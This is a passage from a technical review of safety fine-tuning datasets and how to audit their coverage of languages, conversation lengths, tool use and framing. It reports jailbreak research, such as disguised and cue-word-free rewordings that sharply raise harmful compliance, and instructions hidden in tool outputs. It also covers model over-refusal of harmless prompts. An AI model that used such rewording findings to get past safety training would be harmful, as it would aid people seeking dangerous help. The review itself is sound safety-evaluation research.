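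| HH-RLHF, harmless part | About 42,000 preference pairs | Crowdworkers | Several | English | None described | None by design |
| BeaverTails | Over 330,000 question-answer pairs | — | One | English | None described | — |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 44,600 prompts, 265,000 question-answer pairs | Models (77.6%) | One | English | None described | — |
| WildJailbreak | 261,534 prompts with responses | Models | One | English | None described | 49% |
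| WildGuardMix, training part | 86,759 items | Models, chatbot users and annotators | One | English | None described | Included |
| Tülu 3 safety mix | 110,983 prompts | Mostly taken from the two sets above | One | English | None described | — |
| MSafeTemp, training rows | 408,816 prompts with responses | Models, starting from WildGuardMix | One | 44 | None described | 49% |

BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF are organised by topic. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) describes BeaverTails as question-answer pairs with safety labels in 14 categories of harm, along with two collections of more than 360,000 human comparisons each. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) expanded the list to 19 categories and added three levels of severity. They wrote guidelines and sample prompts for each category, then had a model write prompts ranging from minor to severe harm. They also had the model add background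 so that the prompts would not be too short. This procedure ensures that every category appears at different levels of severity, but the model largely determines the setting of each request.

WildJailbreak deliberately varies the wording of its requests. GPT-4 wrote 50,050 direct harmful requests and 50,050 harmless prompts that superficially resemble them. Two models then rewrote the harmful requests using two to seven tactics from the chat logs, producing 82,728 disguised requests. The same procedure turned harmless prompts into 78,706 that look like jailbreaks but ask for nothing harmful. Because of these harmless prompts, a model can't do well by refusing everything that looks like an attack. The dataset fills much of the gap in the tactics table, although all its requests are single messages in English.

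*WildGuard* (2024) introduced WildGuardMix for training a moderation classifier. The dataset combines model-written prompts, real conversations between users and chatbots, and material from human annotators. *Tulu 3* (2024) then used it to train an assistant. The safety part of that assistant's first training stage consists of 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, 50,000 from WildGuardMix and 10,983 from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should not simply comply with. Safety prompts make up about 12% of the 939,344 prompts in that stage, and nine tenths of them come from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix.

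Tülu 3's data also includes 100,000 prompts from Aya, a multilingual collection, but the paper lists languages and safety as separate categories. A model can be trained on many languages and many harmful requests without being trained on many harmful requests in languages other than English. Separate counts for each category would not reveal this gap, because they don't show how many prompts belong to both.

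*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) introduces MSafeTemp, a multilingual safety dataset. Models often refuse to translate harmful requests, so the researchers first had a model replace the harmful phrases with labelled blanks. The model translated this harmless template and then filled the blanks in the new language, using harmful phrases to create requests that should be refused and harmless ones to create matching requests that should be answered. In some versions it used local groups, events or institutions, because a literal translation keeps the concerns of the English original.

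The training data contain 201,024 answers to harmless requests and 207,792 refusals. The translated and localised requests all come from 2,000 English ones, so the dataset varies far more in language than in the aims of the requests. Fluent speakers with expertise in safety agreed with 91% of the harmful labels they checked but only 65% of the harmless ones. When they rejected a harmless label, it was often because a softened or fictional request still seemed harmful.

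The figures for MSafeTemp also show that counting rows can misstate q(c), so developers should count by training weight instead. Neuwinger and colleagues mixed the safety data with about 1.85 million general examples and gave some groups more weight than others. One group of harmless prompts supplied 1% of the rows but 4.5% of the training signal. Across the whole mixture, refusal examples supplied 10.5% of the signal and harmless safety prompts supplied 16%, although there were almost equal numbers of each.

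The general examples came from Dolci, the open collection behind the Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes separate Dolci datasets for supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, with many prompts taken from earlier open collections. Such general data can also affect safety. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) looked in Dolci preference data for concepts that separate preferred from rejected responses. They found that training on these pairs left a model less resistant to jailbreaks than it had been after supervised fine-tuning alone. The effect may depend on the version of the data, since the average safety score of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model rose slightly, from 64.8 to 65.3, after training on its own set of Dolci preferences. Even so, an audit that reads only the examples labelled "safety" could miss others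 that make the model less safe.

None of the descriptions of the seven datasets in the table mentions system prompts or tools, but raw material for such examples exists. Wu and Wei made about two million examples by placing harmful and harmless requests inside emails, web pages and tool outputs from three tests of AI agents. They made them to train monitors that read a model's internal activity, and every example ends with the same refusal, whether or not the request is harmful. The instructions are also hidden in documents, whereas the letting agency's employee gives the harmful instruction personally.

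### Varied prompts, near-identical refusals

As the prompts became more varied, the refusals stayed much the same. In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the variety of wording in about 100,000 responses from each of three safety datasets with that in 100,000 responses from the general part of Tülu 3's data.

| Responses from | Entropy of single words | Distinct two-word sequences |
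|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 9.18 | 4.8% |
| WildGuardMix | 11.11 | 15.2% |
| Tülu 3 safety data | 10.05 | 10.3% |
| Tülu 3 general data | 12.05 | 20.5% |

Entropy measures how hard it is to predict which word comes up. If the unit is bits, as is usual, 12.05 is equivalent to an even choice among about 4,200 words, and 9.18 to an even choice among about 580. The last column is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number. Liu and colleagues give an entropy of 9.2 and a two-word share of 4.8% as averages for the three safety datasets, but those figures are for WildJailbreak alone. The true averages are about 10.1 and 10%, so the datasets are repetitive, but less so than Liu and colleagues report.

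WildJailbreak is repetitive partly because it reuses refusals. GPT-3.5 wrote one refusal for each direct request, and the disguised versions of that request received the same one. So 132,778 harmful prompts share at most 50,050 refusals, and a response to a disguised request never mentions the disguise. Smaller datasets can be even more repetitive. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) draws every refusal at random from 20 fixed sentences, such as "I can't assist with that", and presents this as a way to avoid overfitting to a single phrase. The 400 preferred responses in *TRACE* contain 222 distinct refusals, with a median length of 14 words.

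Even carefully written refusals would be less varied in wording than general data, because there are fewer ways to decline a request than to answer questions about mathematics, cooking and programming. Liu and colleagues argue that this repetition is harmful because models memorise stock phrases and then produce them in response to harmless prompts. When they raised the share of safety data in training from 0% to 40%, over-refusal on a test of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts rose from 63% to 84%. But the experiment changed the amount of safety data, not the variety of the refusals, and the rate was already 63% with no safety data. A direct test would keep the prompts fixed and vary only how the refusals are written.

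Stock refusals also limit what a model can learn about contexts that the prompts do cover. In the letting agency example, a good response includes the offer of a lawful notice. If a dataset contained thousands of requests from similar offices but paired each with "I can't assist with that", it would contain no example of the useful alternative.

### What closed laboratories disclose

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* reported in 2024 that the safety training data of all frontier models was closed, even for models with open weights. HH-RLHF is a partial exception because it came from Anthropic, a leading laboratory. But Anthropic collected it in 2022 with much weaker models, so it may not resemble the company's current data.

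Laboratories say more about their methods than about their data. For example, OpenAI's accounts of deliberative alignment and safe completions do not give the share of prompts in each language or setting. Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic's safety data was almost all chat at the time of Claude 4, which is more useful for judging coverage, though it is a general description rather than a count.

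Models trained on open data, such as Tülu 2 and Vicuna, failed more often on WildJailbreak's disguised requests than Llama 3 and GPT-4, whose safety data were private. One explanation is that the private data contained more disguised requests. But the models also differed in size, general ability and amount of safety training, and any of these could have produced the gap. A laboratory could settle much of the question of what its data cover without releasing any prompts, by publishing the number of examples for each language, conversation length and set of tools, and the weight each group receives in training.

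## Auditing a dataset for missing contexts

An audit checks how well a dataset covers the contexts in which people make harmful requests. The auditor chooses which features of context to track, labels every example, and counts the combinations of features. The auditor then measures how much the examples repeat one another, compares the counts with how often harmful requests arise in each context, and ranks the gaps. Researchers developed most of the tools for these steps on other material, such as criminal records, generated images and ordinary chat, so there is little direct evidence of how well they work on safety fine-tuning data.

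### Choosing the axes and labelling the examples

An axis is a feature of context with a small set of values, such as the language, the number of earlier turns, the stated purpose or the available tools. No calculation can determine which axes to use. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) presents an automatic search for gaps but leaves this choice to an expert, so the search can't find a gap along an axis the expert omitted. The number of values on each axis matters too. If the auditor only separates single messages from conversations, a two-message chat and a day-long working session count as the same context, but if every number of turns gets its own value, most combinations of values across the axes will be nearly empty.

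A short program can count turns, detect the language and check for tools. Labelling purpose and framing takes judgement, so an auditor with tens of thousands of examples will usually need a language model to do it. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 label 200 prompts that six people had also labelled. Where the model gave usable labels and the people had a single most common answer, the model matched that answer on all 191 prompts for fictional framing. It matched on only 78% for educational framing and 76% for whether the prompt asked for step-by-step instructions. Almost all of these errors were false positives. For example, the model wrongly labelled 36 prompts as having educational framing and missed one that had it. An auditor relying on these labels would count too many framed requests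 and might overlook a gap in the dataset.

The model gave no usable labels for eight prompts, all among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm, and instead responded with a refusal or an offer of support. The overall success rate was 96%, but it was 64% for this group, which matters a great deal to a safety audit. The labels also changed with the response shown alongside the prompt. In an earlier version of the procedure, the model labelled each prompt together with a response, and in 291 of 481 pairs of responses it labelled the same prompt differently. It is therefore safer to label prompts without showing the model the responses.

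People checking labels by hand should sample each label separately. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026), a person agreed with 93 of 100 randomly chosen labels but with only 15 of 25 from two difficult classes. Those labels described answers, but a random sample also reveals little about rare contexts. If the model assigns 298 of 10,000 examples to a context that really has 100, a random check of 100 labels would include only about three of the 298.

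People also disagree with one another. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compared three people with three models given the same detailed definitions. When judging intent, the people disagreed on about 301 of every 1,000 conversations for non-violent crime, which would include the forged council letter, and on 43 for harassment. The models disagreed on 84 and 38, respectively. The models may share the same mistakes, so their greater agreement doesn't show that they were right.

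A majority vote hides such splits. As with ambiguous requests in a chat log, the auditor can count each context twice, once with all the disputed examples and once with none. If a dataset of 10,000 examples has 40 clear and 160 disputed examples of a context, that context's share is between 0.4% and 2%. If the context makes up 12.5% of the target distribution, both counts show a gap.

### Counting combinations

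Gaps often lie in combinations of values, as with Tülu 3, where the paper counts multilingual prompts and safety prompts separately. Asudeh and colleagues show how common this can be with COMPAS, a dataset of 6,889 people with criminal records. They checked sex, age, race and marital status, with a minimum of ten people for each value or combination. Every value met the minimum on its own, but the search found 65 combinations that did not, 19 of which involved only two axes. The dataset included only two widowed Hispanic people, for example. The search reports only the broadest gaps, so it lists widowed Hispanic people but not widowed Hispanic women.

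They then tested whether such a gap matters by training a simple classifier to predict reoffending with no Hispanic women in the training data. Its accuracy was below 50% on 20 Hispanic women, compared with 76% overall. Adding Hispanic women to the training data raised its accuracy on this group, with smaller gains after about 40 women had been added. Overall accuracy stayed at 76%, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have missed both the problem and the improvement.

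Asudeh and colleagues suggest about 30 examples per combination as a rule of thumb. There is no particular reason to use 30 for language models, but auditors can use it to help decide which combinations to list as gaps.

The number of examples needed to fill every combination grows quickly. With 14 categories of harm, 12 languages, five kinds of system prompt and four conversation formats, there are 3,360 combinations, and 30 examples of each would take 100,800 examples. An auditor can settle for covering every pair of values, such as fraud in Slovenian or Slovenian with tools. Each example then counts towards six pairs, so 5,040 well-chosen examples are enough to cover each pair 30 times. After an expert has ruled out impossible combinations, Asudeh and colleagues choose additions by repeatedly picking the combination that fills the most remaining gaps.

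*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) describes a way to compare two datasets by measuring the share of the combinations in the target data that never occur in the training data. A result of 0 means that all of them occur in the training data, and 1 means that none do. A combination counts as present if it occurs in even one training example, so the measure detects missing combinations but not those with too few examples.

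An auditor can test an audit by creating a gap in the dataset on purpose. Asgari Taghanaki, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Capability Gaps in Fine-Tuning Data*, had a model score each training example by how well it supported each of several goals. When they removed examples that supported one goal, that goal's average score fell by 25.6%, while the other goals' scores fell by 2.1%. They worked with medical, legal and programming data, but the same test suits a safety dataset. The auditor could delete most of the long conversations and check whether the audit detects the loss. Their score averages over the whole dataset, so a goal that only 5% of the examples support will score low even if those examples are good and numerous.

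### Measuring repetition

A thousand examples of a context may teach a model little more than fifty if they are nearly identical. The near-duplicate share is the proportion of examples whose similarity to at least one other example is above a chosen level. López-Ávila and colleagues compared each new harmful request only with earlier ones that had the same subtopic and intention, and regenerated it if the text similarity reached 0.86. This check could not catch a sentence that recurred under another subtopic or intention with a different politician's name. Comparing texts at several levels gives a fuller picture. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) checks for texts that are identical apart from capitals and spacing, and for texts that share 13 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words).

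The near-duplicate share depends on the threshold and on the size of the dataset, since each example has more chances of a close match in a larger dataset. Samples of equal size are therefore fairer to compare. Checks that compare wording also miss translations and thorough rewordings. AdvBench, a common test of refusals, contains many rewordings of the same few requests. A check that compares only requests also treats two identical requests as duplicates when one comes in an empty chat and the other in a session with access to email, although they are different examples for this audit.

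Self-BLEU measures the overlap of short word sequences across a whole collection. BLEU is a score for how closely a text matches reference texts, originally used to grade translations. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) gives the formula

Self-BLEU(S) = (1 ÷ |S|) × Σ BLEU(s, all other texts in S), summed over every text s in S.

A lower Self-BLEU score means more varied wording. The running time grows with the square of the number of texts. A collection of 100,000 prompts needs about 10 billion comparisons, so auditors usually have to work with samples. The score doesn't measure context, so a thousand direct requests, each on a different subject, would score low even if none came with a system prompt or an earlier turn.

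Another measure is the number of clusters, or groups of similar examples. Some methods require the auditor to choose this number in advance, so it isn't a finding. Others derive it from a distance setting, which the auditor also chooses. The number doesn't measure how large the clusters are, so a dataset with 86% of its examples in one cluster can have as many clusters as an evenly divided one. Distances between examples usually come from an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings are close together. *From High Recall to High Utility* (2026), which groups descriptions of what customers want, records its embedding model's version because changing it can move the cluster boundaries.

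### Comparing the dataset with real requests

Once the examples have labels, the simplest comparison with the target distribution is the total variation distance:

TV = ½ × Σ |p(c) − q(c)|, summed over all contexts c.

Total variation distance can compare how training examples and harmful requests are distributed across contexts. It is the share of training examples that would have to move to another context for the two distributions to match, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no context in common. It doesn't show which contexts are short of examples, and it can shrink if the auditor merges contexts, because differences within a merged context no longer count.

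Neighbour coverage is the share of target requests that have at least one training example within a set distance, and measuring it requires no labels. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) introduced a version for generated data that sets a separate distance for each real example, based on how close its real neighbours are. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) points out that a few examples can cover a crowded region, and that adding more there may not raise the score. A dataset could therefore score well even if only 1% of its examples involve tools, compared with 12.5% of real requests.

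The auditor can also train a classifier to tell training prompts from real ones, then test it on prompts it has not seen. If the two sets are the same size, accuracy well above 50% means they differ, but not necessarily in context. According to *Synthetic Artifact Auditing* (2025), model-written text differs from real text in vocabulary and structure. Since language models write many safety prompts, the classifier may be separating the two sets by style.

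Accuracy near 50% is also weak evidence, particularly from a small test. In *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), a judge correctly classified 43% of 60 course reviews, half of them real and half model-written. The 95% interval, 32% to 56%, was too wide to show that the judge's accuracy was within the preset margin of ten percentage points from chance.

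### Why embeddings register topic more than context

Clustering and neighbour coverage usually rely on embeddings, which tend to arrange texts by topic because topic determines many of the words in a text. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) explains this mathematically. If each document's words come from a mixture of topics, each topic has a central point in the embedding space, and each document lies among the central points of its topics. Real prompts don't fit this assumption as neatly, but the explanation helps show why auditors can expect to see prompts arranged by topic.

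In the letting agency example, the direct request for a forged council letter and the working session that ends with the letter to flat 4 share a subject and many words. Their embeddings would probably be close, so neighbour coverage would count the working session as covered by the direct request. Direct requests for a forged letter and for help tracking a former partner would be far apart, although their context is the same. If the auditor embeds only the last message, the embedding omits most of the context, which is in the system prompt, earlier turns and tools.

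Embeddings also capture implied meaning poorly, and disguised requests depend on it. *Position* (2025) compares embedding models on seven tests of implied meaning, such as a speaker's attitude. S-BERT, a widely used model, averaged 64.8%, barely above the 62.2% of a baseline that represents a text only by which tokens it contains.

One remedy is to have a language model describe the context and embed the description instead of the conversation. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, did something similar to test whether language models simulating users behave like real ones. They gave each simulator the goals of real WildChat users. When they embedded the raw conversations, every simulator looked close to the real users, because the conversations overlapped in wording and subject. They then had a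 model describe how each user behaved, such as how explicit the requests were and when the user gave background information. They embedded these descriptions, grouped them into 500 clusters and compared how real and simulated users were distributed among them.

On programming tasks, the divergence between the best simulator and real users was 0.246, much larger than the 0.028 between two groups of real users. The second figure is a useful baseline because even two samples of real requests never match exactly. To check the clusters, 15 people looked at sets of three descriptions, two of them from the same cluster, and picked out the odd one 86.7% of the time. The conversations were ordinary programming and writing tasks in English, so the method still needs testing on harmful requests.

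### A worked example

In this invented example, an audit sorts harmful requests into four contexts: direct chat, long conversations, tool use, and framed requests, which give an innocent-looking purpose such as fiction or research.

| Context | Target share | Training share | Harmful compliance rate | Failures per 1,000 harmful requests | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct chat | 45% | 86% | 1% | 4.5 | 5.4% |
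| Framed request | 25% | 9% | 8% | 20 | 24.1% |
| Long conversation | 17.5% | 4% | 12% | 21 | 25.3% |
| Tool use | 12.5% | 1% | 30% | 37.5 | 45.2% |
| All contexts | 100% | 100% | — | 83 | 100% |

The differences between the target and training shares are 41, 16, 13.5 and 11.5 percentage points. Half their sum is 41 points, so the total variation distance is 0.41. To match the target, 41 of every 100 training examples would have to move from direct chat to the other contexts.

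The expected failure rate on the target distribution is

0.45 × 1% + 0.25 × 8% + 0.175 × 12% + 0.125 × 30% = 8.3%.

The failure rate is 2.4% when each context is weighted by its share of the training data. A developer who tested on a held-out part of the dataset would get this lower figure, because that part would have the same mix of contexts as the training data. Tool use accounts for one in eight harmful requests but 45% of the failures.

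The distance alone would not have pointed to tool use. A dataset with 86% direct chat, 1% framed requests, 0.5% long conversations and 12.5% tool use also has a distance of 0.41, although its share of tool use matches the target exactly. The distance does help interpret a classifier's accuracy. If the test has equal numbers of training and real prompts, a classifier that uses only the context can reach an accuracy of at most (1 + TV) ÷ 2, or 70.5%. A classifier that is given the full text and scores 95% must therefore be using other differences, such as style.

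To rank the gaps, the auditor multiplies each context's target share by its failure rate and, if needed, by a severity weight. Tool use may warrant a higher weight because an assistant with tools may send the forged letter as well as write it. If each tool-use failure counts three times as much as any other, tool use accounts for 71% of the weighted total. The auditor can then use the training share to help choose a remedy. The target share of tool use is 12.5 times its training share, so a lack of examples is a plausible cause of the failures. If tool use were already common in the training data, the auditor would have more reason to examine the quality of the responses.

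The ranking depends heavily on the target shares, which are hard to estimate. Suppose tool use makes up 6.25% of harmful requests and direct chat's share rises to make up the difference. The overall failure rate falls to 6.5%, and long conversations account for the most failures (32%), followed by framed requests (31%) and tool use (29%). But if the target shares are right and judges put the compliance rate for tool use anywhere between 20% and 40%, tool use still ranks first. In this example, the auditor would gain more from better data on how often people make harmful requests with tools than from a better judge.

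### How reliable the measured failure rates are

An audit needs repeated trials to measure compliance rates, because a model may refuse a request once and fulfil it the next time. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, therefore ran every test item 40 times on each model. They also show why nobody can test a context completely. They built test items by applying techniques from a list of 397 to harmful requests, and there are about ten million ways to choose three techniques for a single request. A measured r(c) is therefore always an estimate that depends on which requests the tester sampled.

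A context can also look dangerous only because its test requests are harder. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) faced this problem in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* when they compared how often models refused prompts about different social groups, because some groups appeared more often in toxic prompts. They calculated separate refusal rates for toxic and harmless prompts, then combined them using the same mix for every group. An auditor can do the same with categories of harm, or avoid the problem with a matched test.

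Most testers also use language models to judge the answers. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judges on answers from 21 models. The judges gave very similar figures for over-refusal but substantially different ones for harmful compliance, which is the measure needed to rank gaps. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), agreement between pairs of safety judges ranged from 0.47 to 0.66 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Averages over many answers still showed broadly the same trends with each judge, so judges that disagree on single answers may still identify the same context as the worst.

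Labellers sometimes agree closely. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two people labelled 185 answers to harmful requests. They agreed in 183 cases on whether the model had refused, and in 182 of the 183 cases where both gave a definite answer on whether it had complied unsafely. Two automatic judges matched the final human labels for refusal on 182 and 183 answers, and for unsafe compliance on 178 and 177. Most of their errors on unsafe compliance were safe answers labelled unsafe.

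Partial help seems harder to judge. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), automatic labels matched one person's labels on 35 of 38 cases of compliance but only 5 of 27 cases of safe help. A good response to the letter to flat 4, which declines the forgery and offers a lawful notice, might well count as safe help. If contexts that involve real work produce more answers of this kind, judges will be least reliable in the contexts the data covers least. The auditor should report r(c) separately for each judge, have people read a sample of the partial answers, and check whether the ranking changes.

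### How data pipelines create gaps

A dataset can start with good coverage and lose it during production. Many developers generate several responses to each request, keep the acceptable ones and discard requests that have none. If a(c) is the share of requests from context c that survive a filter, the new training share is

q′(c) = q(c) × a(c) ÷ Σ q(k) × a(k), summed over all contexts k.

Filtering reduces a context's share of the dataset only when its examples survive at a below-average rate. If the model being trained writes its own refusals, the contexts that lose share are probably the ones where it most needs examples.

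Suppose the developer in the worked example collects requests in exactly the target proportions and keeps those that the model refuses on the first attempt. Tool use falls from 12.5% of the dataset to 9.5%. The loss is modest, but a pipeline may also filter for quality, length and agreement between judges. Three filters with the same survival rates would reduce tool use to 5.4%.

López-Ávila and colleagues lost nearly a fifth of their requests this way. The first version of their pipeline kept no record of discarded requests, and they found out how many they had lost only because a later version saved them. In one repair, they paired each failed request with a general refusal taken from another request. This restores the request to the dataset, and a count of contexts would show no gap. But the borrowed refusal contains nothing specific to the request, so the example can't teach the model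 what to offer instead.

Automatic cleaning poses a similar risk, because rare examples can look like errors. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes a method for removing faulty examples from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's crowdworker dataset. The method includes a rule that exempts unusual prompts from deletion. This rule protected 2,409 prompts, of which only 39 were confirmed errors.

Filtering can also change the balance between harmful and harmless requests. Lyu and Rahmani started with 1,007 benign prompts, 1,007 harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, and 1,006 harmful prompts. They generated three responses to each and looked for pairs in which one response was better under their rules. Only 73 of the final 465 pairs came from harmful prompts, whose share fell from 33% to 16%. One likely reason is that the model often refused a harmful prompt in all three responses, and two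 equally good refusals give no preference to learn from. When Lyu and Rahmani later removed 22 pairs that a second labelling method had scored as ties, 13 came from harmful prompts.

A developer can catch such losses by saving every discarded example with its context and the reason for discarding it, and repeating the count after each stage. Lyu and Rahmani kept such records for their last filter, which removed 16 of 481 pairs. Eleven had responses of equal rank, and the other five had at least one response that fell outside the rules. But the harmful sources supplied only 79 of the 481 pairs that entered this filter, so most of the shift had happened at an earlier stage.

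## Testing the same request in other wording, languages and conversation lengths

An audit can find contexts with few training examples and high compliance rates, but it can't show that the context itself causes the failures. A matched test gives better evidence of this because it presents the same harmful request in two contexts.

### How to build a matched test

The tester writes a second version of each harmful request in a set, changing one feature, such as the wording, the language or the number of earlier turns. The same design can compare chat with tool use. If the tester translated a request for a forged council letter into Slovenian and also removed the word "forge", a rise in compliance could come from either change. To study both changes, the tester needs four versions: the original, a translation, a rewording, and a translation of the rewording.

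Each harmful request also needs a harmless control that goes through the same change. For the forged letter, this could be a request for a letter in the agency's own name. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) makes such controls automatically. A language model lists the harmless parts of a harmful request and then changes only what it must to remove the harm. The researchers then check that GPT-4o answers the new request. This catches leftover harm, but it would also reject any harmless request that GPT-4o wrongly refuses, and a study of over-refusal needs those requests.

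The controls help the tester interpret a change in compliance, or the lack of one.

| Harmful compliance in the new context | Answers to the harmless controls | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Good in both contexts | Safety behaviour did not carry over |
| Rises | Often refused before, good now | The model refuses less of everything in the new context |
| Stays low | Good in both contexts | Safety behaviour carried over |
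| Stays low | Poor in the new context | The model can't do the task there, so the low rate is weak evidence of safety |

Each new version of a request must keep the original aim. For example, a request for a forged council letter might be reworded into a request for a letter that merely mentions the council, which a model could write without doing anything wrong. To check this, testers can ask people who have not seen the originals what the sender of each new version wants. It also helps to judge every answer against the original aim, using the same judge and instructions for both versions.

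Because every request appears in both contexts, the tester can compare the answers pair by pair. Let a be the number of requests that the model fulfils only in the new context, and b the number that it fulfils only in the original one. With n requests, the compliance rate changes by

(a − b) ÷ n.

If the context made no difference, each of the a + b requests whose outcome changed would be equally likely to have changed in either direction. The exact McNemar test calculates how often chance would then produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. Suppose a model fulfils 10 of 200 requests in both contexts, 15 only in the new one and 4 only in the original. Its compliance rate rises from 7% to 12.5%, and the test gives a probability of about 0.02. A test that treated the two sets of answers as separate samples would give about 0.06.

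OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) uses the same test to compare two models on identical prompts. The new model scored 7.7 points lower than its predecessor for hate and 5.1 points lower for sexual content, but only the drop for sexual content was statistically significant. A larger change can therefore be less reliable than a smaller one, for example when its category has fewer prompts or more answers that change in both directions.

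### Cue words and near-duplicates in common tests

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) of the data-labelling company Labelbox applied a version of this design to wording. They studied AdvBench (520 harmful requests) and HarmBench (200), two of the most widely used tests of refusal.

They began by listing the 40 most frequent words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases in the combined tests. Many were cue words such as "steal". Others, such as "without getting caught", combine ordinary words to express an explicit wish to avoid detection. The list doesn't show how many requests contain a cue word, but *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) searched AdvBench for words from eight categories, including violence, drugs and fraud, and found at least 120 requests without any of them.

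Golchin and Wetter also used embeddings to look for near-duplicates. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench's requests had a near-identical partner. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of a same-sized sample from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. HarmBench was much more varied, and about 16% of its requests had a close match at 0.85, compared with 3.5% of a maths sample of the same size.

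Some of the high similarity among AdvBench's requests probably comes from their style, since many open with the same words. Golchin and Wetter chose an embedding model that should limit this effect. Duplicates affect statistics as well as coverage, because near-copies add little independent evidence. Keeping one request from each group of duplicates reduced AdvBench from 520 requests to 207. A confidence interval calculated as if all 520 were independent would be about 37% narrower than one based on 207.

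### What happened when the cue words were gone

Golchin and Wetter then compared ten models' answers to the original requests and to reworded versions without cue words. They also tried StrongREJECT, a third set of harmful requests that they had not used to design the rewording.

| Test | Requests | Mean compliance, original wording | Range across models | Mean compliance, reworded | Range across models |
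|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 0% to 17.87% | 87.54% | 79.71% to 95.65% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 0.5% to 36% | 79.10% | 70.5% to 89% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 0% to 20.49% | 88.06% | 73.96% to 96.53% |

Every model's compliance rate rose steeply on every test. The original scores poorly predicted which models would do best on the reworded requests. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest compliance rates on the original HarmBench requests, 0.5% each, but the two highest on the reworded ones.

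The overall failure rate depends on how often people make requests like the reworded ones. If these made up 10% of harmful requests and the rest resembled AdvBench's originals, the overall rate would be about 12%; if they made up 50%, it would be about 46%. Golchin and Wetter argue that even minimally skilled offenders rarely use openly incriminating language, but they did not compare their reworded requests with chat logs. Their results therefore help estimate r(c), the compliance rate in a context, but not p(c), the context's share of harmful requests.

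### How much of the rise comes from cue words

GPT-5.1 both reworded the requests and judged the answers, so the same error could affect both steps. The grading instructions also differed, because an answer to an original request counted as a failure if it was unsafe, while an answer to a reworded request also had to contain details that someone could use in practice. Golchin and Wetter compared the judge with human ratings, and instructed it to rate an answer as safer if the rewording had lost the original aim. Judging errors are unlikely to explain most of the rise. If half of the failures on the reworded AdvBench requests were wrongly judged, the failure rate would still be about 44%, more than ten times the original rate.

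The cause of the rise is less certain, because the rewriting both removed cue words and moved requests into fictional settings. A fictional setting can give a model an apparently innocent reason to answer, whatever words the request contains. Testing each change separately would show how much it contributed. Testing harmless requests in the same fictional settings would show whether the models had become more willing to answer everything.

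*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* provides evidence that models respond to more than cue words. The researchers compared refusals across four groups of 120 existing prompts: harmful requests with cue words, harmful requests without them, harmless prompts designed to sound harmful, and ordinary harmless prompts. They planned the comparison in advance and did not rewrite any prompts. In a regression that included both harmful aim and alarming wording, a harmful aim multiplied the odds of refusal by about 167 and alarming wording by about 9. The prompts were not matched across groups, which came from different datasets and may have differed in other ways.

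The two results can both be right. A request for help with insider trading contains none of the listed cue words, but its aim is obvious. Golchin and Wetter's rewording left the aim for the reader to infer. Models may recognise an openly stated harmful aim however it is worded, but often miss one that is only implied. If so, replacing "steal" with synonyms in the training data would help little, and developers would need examples where the aim has to be inferred from the details of the request.

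*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) measures how far individual words push a model towards or away from refusal, and finds some that have an effect when added to an otherwise unchanged request. Adding a word comes closer to changing one thing at a time than rewriting the whole request does, but it disguises the request much less.

Golchin and Wetter say only that safety training "likely" relies on the same cue words as the public tests, because they examined the tests and not the models' training data. They note that a rewording based on public tests worked on models from many developers. This gives their explanation some support, but training data with many disguised requests could still have lacked anything like these fictional settings. Developers may also have trained on requests from AdvBench or HarmBench, which have been public for years, and that would lower the rates for the original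 wording even if cue words played no part. Retraining models on reworded requests would test the explanation more directly.

The choice of models and settings also limits the result. Golchin and Wetter ran Gemini 3 Pro with little reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash with none, and a non-reasoning version of Grok 4. Models that reason about a safety policy before they answer might recognise more of the implied aims.

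OpenAI reports high refusal rates for GPT-6 Astra on a fixed set of adversarial prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which makes the result better evidence of generalisation than a test with familiar attacks. Older models did worse, partly because the attacks were designed to defeat them. The test doesn't compare each prompt with an openly worded version, so it can't show how much the wording still affects Astra's refusals.

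### When a detector learns the words

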